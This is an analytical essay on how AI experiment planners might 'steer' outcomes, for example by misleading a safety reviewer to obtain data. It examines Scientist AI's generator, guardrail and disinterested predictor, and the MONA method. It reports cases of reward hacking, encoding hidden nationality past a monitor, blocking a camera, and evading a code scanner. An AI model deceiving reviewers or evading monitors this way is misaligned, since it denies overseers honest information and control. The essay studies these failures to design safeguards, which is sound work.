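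Independent reviewers can identify steering in general because they can judge whether a step is proper, not just whether it matches a document. Without the other four conditions, they would have nothing to judge. The sponsor of PARADIGM-HF, Novartis, collected and analysed the data, and an academic statistician repeated the analyses. That check would expose a wrong calculation, but not a blood test that someone had altered before it reached the database. A planner also has more to gain from deceiving reviewers than from deceiving anyone else.

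### Useful steps that nobody foresaw

A fixed plan, if applied strictly, would forbid any good change that researchers think of after the plan is set. In the October 2026 chemistry campaign, for example, it would have stopped the chemists from replacing one of the two incompatible ingredients.

Researchers change a clinical trial's rules through amendments. About a year after PARADIGM-HF began, its organizers restricted entry to patients whose hearts pumped more weakly than the original rules required. At some point they also relaxed a limit on how far kidney function could fall during the run-in. The 2014 paper dates the first change but not the second. The date matters because a change made before researchers see any comparative results can't be a response to them.

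If the new step affects the volunteers, researchers have to get their consent again and take any new risk back to the ethics board. They also have to treat a new target as a separate question with its own analysis. These requirements can delay a harmless improvement by weeks, and they can't guarantee that an approved change was made honestly.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for a late change. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* considers a trial that switches its main outcome partway through for reasons outside the trial. In its simulations, an uncorrected test gave false positives up to about 6% of the time, while a corrected test stayed close to the intended 2.5%. The correction also reduced the chance of detecting a real effect, in one case from 62% to 48%. It is valid only if the reason for the change really is external, which someone has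 to check.

Such a correction is harder to justify when the people proposing it have already seen the results, as the chemists had. They can still treat everything up to that point as exploration, report it, and test the new idea on fresh data under a new plan. That may mean another 96 reactions for a laboratory with robots, but it could mean another four years and thousands more patients for a trial like PARADIGM-HF.

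## Planner designs that allow preparation and limit steering

In a clinical trial, some people write the plan and others review it. The designers of an automatic planner can use the same checks, but they can also choose how to credit a step that yields no data. In recent proposals, the credit comes from a score for whole experiments, from people who consult a neutral predictor, or from a human overseer's judgment.

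### An experiment generator

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a research cycle for Scientist AI. The system keeps a posterior over theories that explain the data so far. A neural network called the experiment generator proposes experiments, people carry them out or simulate them, and the results go into the dataset for the next cycle. The more information an experiment should yield about the theories, the more often the generator proposes it, so people see a range of good experiments and not only the best one.

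Calculating the expected information gain of every candidate would take too long, so another network learns to estimate it from invented examples. For each example, the system draws an experiment e, a theory θ from the posterior, and a result y that the theory could produce. The network's training target is

log₂ [ p(y | θ, e) / p(y | e) ]

The average of this target over many examples of one experiment equals the expected information gain, which is 0.714 bits for the protein assay with the reagent.

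The generator is trained entirely inside the model, so events in the laboratory never reward it. It can still propose steering, because a model that includes the safety reviewer also predicts what a misleading application would achieve. If the generator proposes the poor assay, the reagent campaign and the misleading permit campaign with probabilities proportional to their gains of 0.029, 0.714 and 0.714 bits, it will propose the permit campaign 49% of the time, as often as the reagent campaign.

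Since people run the experiments, somebody has to send that application, and a chemist who reads an instruction to leave out the hazard estimate can refuse. But this safeguard works only if the instruction is clear enough for the chemist to understand its effect.

### Bundling preparation with measurement

The generator scores each experiment separately, as a greedy planner does, so it gives credit for making the reagent only if a single design includes both that step and the assay.

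A bundle has to be long enough to include the experiments that justify the preparation. Suppose a laboratory has many samples, each with a 50% chance of containing the protein, and making the reagent takes 30 slots. A bundle with one assay takes 31 slots and yields 0.714 bits, which is less than the 0.90 bits from running the poor assay on 31 different samples. But if one batch of reagent serves 20 samples, a bundle with 20 assays yields 14.3 bits in 50 slots, compared with 1.45 bits for 50 runs of the poor assay. Equipment that serves a laboratory for years would need a bundle that lasts years. A generator that scores such bundles is planning whole campaigns, so it has the same incentive to steer as a lookahead planner.

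Long bundles also make steering hard to spot. In a protocol of 40 steps, "attach the short version of the risk summary" looks like paperwork. The protocol is scored as a whole, so the score doesn't show what each step contributes. A supervisor who checks ten of the steps at random will miss a single bad one 75% of the time.

The supervisor could instead change one step at a time and rescore the bundle. Taking out the reagent lowers the score from 0.714 to 0.029 bits, and so does putting the hazard estimate back into the misleading application. The supervisor can't tell from the scores which of these steps is proper, but can narrow the search to steps that affect the score. This check fails if the bundle misleads the reviewer in two ways and either alone would be enough to mislead, because correcting one of them leaves the score unchanged.

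### Leaving tampering out of the model

Bengio and colleagues warn that a system that designs real experiments might try to tamper with the "sources of information gain". They propose excluding such hacking from the experiment's scope and treating the system's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which it plans. They expect this to keep the system from devising plans that alter its own code or alter the environment in unintended ways.

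The remedy works best for the code. If the modelled world doesn't include the learner's memory, no action in that world can overwrite it, so a plan to do so gains nothing.

It is much harder to apply to the environment, because preparation also changes the sources of information. If the model holds the assay fixed whatever the planner does, the reagent's value falls from 0.714 to 0.029 bits. If the model excludes only improper changes, someone has to specify which changes are improper. Treating the system's computations as external also doesn't remove the reward for misleading the safety reviewer, who is part of the environment.

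Excluding an effect from the model removes the planner's incentive to cause it, but also prevents the planner from predicting it when it happens by accident. Suppose the reagent leaves a residue that ruins the detector in half of all runs, turning the reading into a coin toss. The error rate is then 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 50% = 27.5%, and the assay yields 0.151 bits. A planner whose model assumes that its actions can't damage the detector still predicts 0.714 bits.

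The excluded world must at least be consistent with the data. Bengio and colleagues point out that conditioning on something the training data rule out makes the conditional probability zero divided by zero, so any answer fits. A world in which editing a log leaves it unchanged could cause this problem if the data contain thousands of edited logs. Asking what would happen if a lock had prevented the edit avoids the contradiction.

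### Screening proposals with a guardrail

Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail to keep the generator from proposing dangerous or unethical experiments. Each proposal must pass this check before anyone acts on it. Scientist AI can itself serve as the guardrail. It estimates the probability that a proposal violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and rejects the proposal if that probability is too high. When the estimate is uncertain, it applies a stricter threshold.

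A rule against deceiving reviewers applies to the action itself, so the guardrail can reject the misleading application and accept the reagent even though the two score equally.

Considering every plausible interpretation of a rule catches more steering but also blocks more preparation. Suppose a rule has ten plausible interpretations, and each has an independent 3% chance of forbidding some routine step. The probability that at least one forbids it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold would block the step.

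Some steering will also get through. If half of the generator's proposals involve steering and the guardrail classifies 95% of each kind correctly, 5% of the proposals it accepts will involve steering. A designer might then train the generator on the guardrail's decisions so that fewer proposals are rejected. But this would reward any wording that gets a plan accepted, whether or not the plan is honest. *MONA* gives a similar example, in which an agent trained against a scanner for malicious code could learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

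### A predictor trained on a fixed dataset

Bengio's group at LawZero, the organization now building Scientist AI, has since concentrated on the system's predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that learns from a fixed dataset to estimate the posterior probability of statements about the world.

Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the records. Direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a claim attributed to a particular source, and the predictor has to infer whether it is true. This helps with falsified records. If a laboratory's logbook lists an assay as positive, the dataset records only that the logbook contains that entry. But a direct instrument reading counts as a fact, so a heater hidden beside the thermometer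 would still mislead the predictor unless a data-quality check caught it.

The training must also have consequence invariance, which means that a predictor or its training does not depend on any preference among the later effects of its predictions. The training may not reward a predictor, or choose between saved versions of it, based on what happens when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, such as whether a reviewer will refuse a permit, but training never favours an estimate because it would help to get the permit.

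The formal definition uses reshufflings of possible futures. A reshuffling σ matches each possible world with another that has the same past, and it leaves all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question about y given x,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

For example, if the prior treats heads and tails on a future coin toss alike, swapping them throughout the question must not change the answer. A predictor that favoured heads because it preferred the world that followed would fail. The true posterior always passes. The dataset D lies in the past, so σ doesn't change it, and therefore

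P(σy | σx, D) = P₀(σy, σx, D) / P₀(σx, D) = P₀(y, x, D) / P₀(x, D) = P(y | x, D)

where P₀ is the prior. A half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors and fail, so Bengio and colleagues require the property only of the training process and its objective.

### A random walk that follows its forecast

The main illustration is a point that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so requiring accuracy alone doesn't prevent the predictor from steering the point in either direction.

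To bring the point to position 5 and keep it there, a predictor could forecast a 75% chance of a step to the right whenever the point is below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it is above. At positions 3 and −3 it would forecast 75%. But the example has a mirror symmetry between left and right, so a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right at z) = 1 − Q(right at −z)

If it forecasts 75% at position 3, it must forecast 25% at −3. It can't pull the point towards 5 from every side.

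The predictor can pull the point towards zero, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because zero is its own mirror image. A predictor that forecasts a 75% chance of a step towards zero from either side satisfies the equation. In the long run, the point would then spend 78% of its time at zero or one step away. With forecasts of 50%, it would typically be about 100 steps from zero after 10,000 steps. In a variant where the positions form a circle and the starting point is random, the predictor can't favour any position because none is special.

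The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the situation has. A safety reviewer's decision has no obvious symmetries. Granting the permit leads to new data, refusing it doesn't, and simply swapping the two would probably change the prior probabilities. In this case, the main protection is the informal requirement that nothing in training rewards the predictor for getting permits.

Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error before training starts, and the second is the largest factor by which training could increase such a share. If the share were one in a million and training could increase it a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers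 should be small but don't measure them. The argument also concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, while misleading a safety reviewer might take only one hazard estimate that is a little too low.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can affect the outcome in real laboratories too. Suppose a committee will fund a follow-up study if the predictor gives a compound at least a 50% chance of proving active within a year. The chance is 60% with funding and 10% without it, because few people will look if the study isn't funded. The predictor would therefore be accurate whether it forecast 60% or 10%.

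Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating the published forecast as an action and asking the predictor about its effects. A forecast q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

In the example, 10% and 60% both satisfy the equation. A program outside the predictor, called the scaffold, then chooses between them using rules that people wrote and can audit. If the committee instead funded only compounds with forecasts below 50%, no forecast would satisfy the equation. The scaffold could then publish the forecast with the smallest error, which is just under 50% and about ten points too low.

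The outcome can depend on the rule for choosing between forecasts. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) suggests picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If this means the forecast with the highest entropy, the scaffold picks 60%, which happens to win the funding. A planner scored on information would choose the same forecast for a worse reason. The scaffold could instead publish both conditional forecasts, 60% with funding and 10% without, and let the committee decide.

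### When advice shapes the next dataset

The safety argument assumes that nobody chose the training data to bring about a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues consider such a choice difficult to make and very unlikely to happen by accident, and their analysis does not cover deliberate attacks of this kind. A supplier could attempt such an attack by paying only for experiments in which its reagent does well. Each record would be true and correctly labelled, but the posterior would favour the reagent unless the predictor accounted for how the supplier had chosen the experiments.

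The predictor's advice can also affect its successor's data. Results obtained by following the advice can't influence the current training run, but they may enter a larger dataset for the next one. In the ideal case this does no harm, because the advice depends only on data already recorded, which is Rubin's condition for ignoring how a learner's data were chosen, and because the formal model explicitly represents which observations people selected.

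If the model is wrong, the loop can preserve the error, as it did for the planner that gave every field plot the largest dose of fertilizer. The next planner would start with a dataset full of large doses and might recommend more of them.

A subtler problem is that a laboratory will naturally keep predictors whose advice produced a lot of data, including data obtained by misleading reviewers, and drop those whose advice produced little. This process selects predictors by the consequences of their advice, even if each training run does not. If every new version were a copy of one that the laboratory had kept, a trait that doubled the odds of being kept would spread from 1% of versions to 56% in seven rounds. LawZero's plan to start each predictor from random values would largely prevent this inheritance, but the dataset and the designers' habits would still carry over. The view that harmful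 selection is very unlikely to happen by accident is more plausible for data that many people gathered for unrelated purposes than for data that one series of predictors recommended.

### A system that doesn't seek evidence

Fornasiere and colleagues explain that when two theories fit all past observations equally well, Scientist AI averages over both. It performs no experiments and has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world". For the protein question, it would answer 50% and not investigate further. It would give no credit to either the misleading application or the reagent.

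Fornasiere and colleagues propose this detachment for a machine because nobody yet knows whether AI can handle the responsibility that comes with having interests. One objection is that good science requires people to look for evidence, since a researcher who is content to average over two theories will never build the instrument that could decide between them. They don't claim, however, that human science should be so detached.

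So people or a scaffold must do the seeking instead. People can choose the questions and use the predictor to compare campaigns, or a scaffold can do this automatically with something like the experiment generator. The two campaigns then tie again, because an honest predictor will give 0.714 bits for each. Bengio and colleagues do not analyze the safety of scaffolds that act as agents, and most of the incentive to steer would now lie in those scaffolds.

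The predictor makes steering easier to expose. A supervisor can ask it whether the reviewer would still grant the permit after reading the hazard estimate. Better still, the reviewer can ask it how likely the invasive assay is to cause bleeding. If reviewers routinely did this, omitting the estimate from an application would have little effect.

### Letting the overseer supply the foresight

The method in *MONA*, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, keeps a planner that acts but removes its own foresight. Its developers at Google DeepMind designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise the rewards of all the steps that follow, as a lookahead planner would. MONA adjusts each action to raise only

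immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects. She gives it without seeing the action's results, and later rewards are not credited to the action.

In the protein example, making the reagent has an immediate gain of zero. An overseer who understands the chemistry expects 0.714 bits from the next slot and gives making the reagent that much approval, so the planner makes it. The planner gains nothing from misleading the safety reviewer, because the permit and its data arrive in a later step, but it does gain from misleading the overseer, because her approval counts in the current step. If she can't tell that an application leaves something out, she may approve it as if it were complete.

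Bundling several actions into one step weakens this protection, because MONA does not prevent steering within a single step. *MONA* advises designers to keep each step too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. A design such as "apply for the permit, then run the invasive assay" would put the deception and its reward into one step.

### Tests with code, loans and a camera

In each of three experiments, an early action can corrupt the score for a later one. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead they optimized.

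In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests that a poor program could pass. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers repeated the training ten times with each method.

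The next experiment used invented loan applications. The correct decision matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and the applicant's nationality in all of them. The model first had to rewrite each application without the nationality, with a monitor checking the rewrite, and then decide from the rewritten text. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone, describing the finances of an English applicant more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with the same income and expenses. It scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet its average penalty from the monitor was below 0.002 out of 1. When trained with MONA, the model did about as well as is possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions. The researchers ran each method five times.

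The last experiment most closely resembles tampering with an instrument. On a small grid, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead pushes one box in front of the camera and then gets both boxes into the hole. Like making a reagent, blocking the camera earns no immediate reward. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, though it could often still do the task well without blocking the camera.

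These three tasks are small and artificial, and only the last has more than two steps. In a fourth task, which simulated auctions, ordinary training didn't produce the collusion the researchers had expected, so they couldn't tell whether MONA would have prevented it.

In a further loan test, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the hidden nationality returned. A laboratory overseer who approves preparations according to how much data they eventually produce would likewise reward steering that produces data.

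MONA doesn't guarantee good behaviour even when the overseer follows the rules. It removes a reward for long-term scheming, but the model may have learned elsewhere to scheme or may find a harmful plan by accident. *MONA* cites the researcher Richard Ngo, who had earlier questioned the value of short-sighted training because a model might learn to pursue goals anyway.

The designs treat the two matching campaigns quite differently:

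| Design | Making the reagent | Misleading the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Generator that scores single steps | No credit | No credit |
| Generator that scores bundles | 0.714 bits | 0.714 bits |
| Bundles with a guardrail | 0.714 bits, unless wrongly blocked | Blocked, if the guardrail recognizes it |
| Disinterested predictor alone | No credit, but forecasts its value | No credit, but forecasts its effect |
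| MONA | Whatever the overseer expects | No credit for the later permit |

### When the overseer can't see why a preparation helps

An overseer can approve a preparation without being sure it will work. Even with a one-in-twenty chance of success, the reagent is worth more than two runs of the poor assay, so a sceptical chemist would still approve strongly enough for the planner to go ahead.

The planner loses much more if she sees no point in the reagent step and gives it no approval. The planner then runs the poor assay twice and forgoes 0.657 bits. *MONA* makes the same point with a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so a program trained with MONA would have found it hard to learn. *MONA* accepts this limitation and doesn't recommend the method for current systems. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a high information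 score in a laboratory doesn't show whether a baffling step was brilliant preparation or well-hidden steering.

The planner could explain the step before the reviewer rates it, but then it would also learn which explanations win approval. She could consult a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. *MONA* warns that in the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning the cause. The disinterested predictor has the same weakness if she asks it only for a number. A theorem in *MONA* shows that if the approval perfectly forecasts the best achievable future reward, the planner acts exactly as an ideal lookahead planner would. When the reward is information, that includes misleading the reviewer. She therefore has to ask how the step works as well as how much it will yield.

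For a reagent, she can also test the assay on samples whose contents she already knows. If the reagent lowers the error rate from 40% to 5%, she has a reason to approve the preparation that doesn't depend on how the planner's campaign turns out. She can't check a permit application this way, because the assay would be no more accurate whether the application was complete or missing a page, so she would have to judge applications by reading them.
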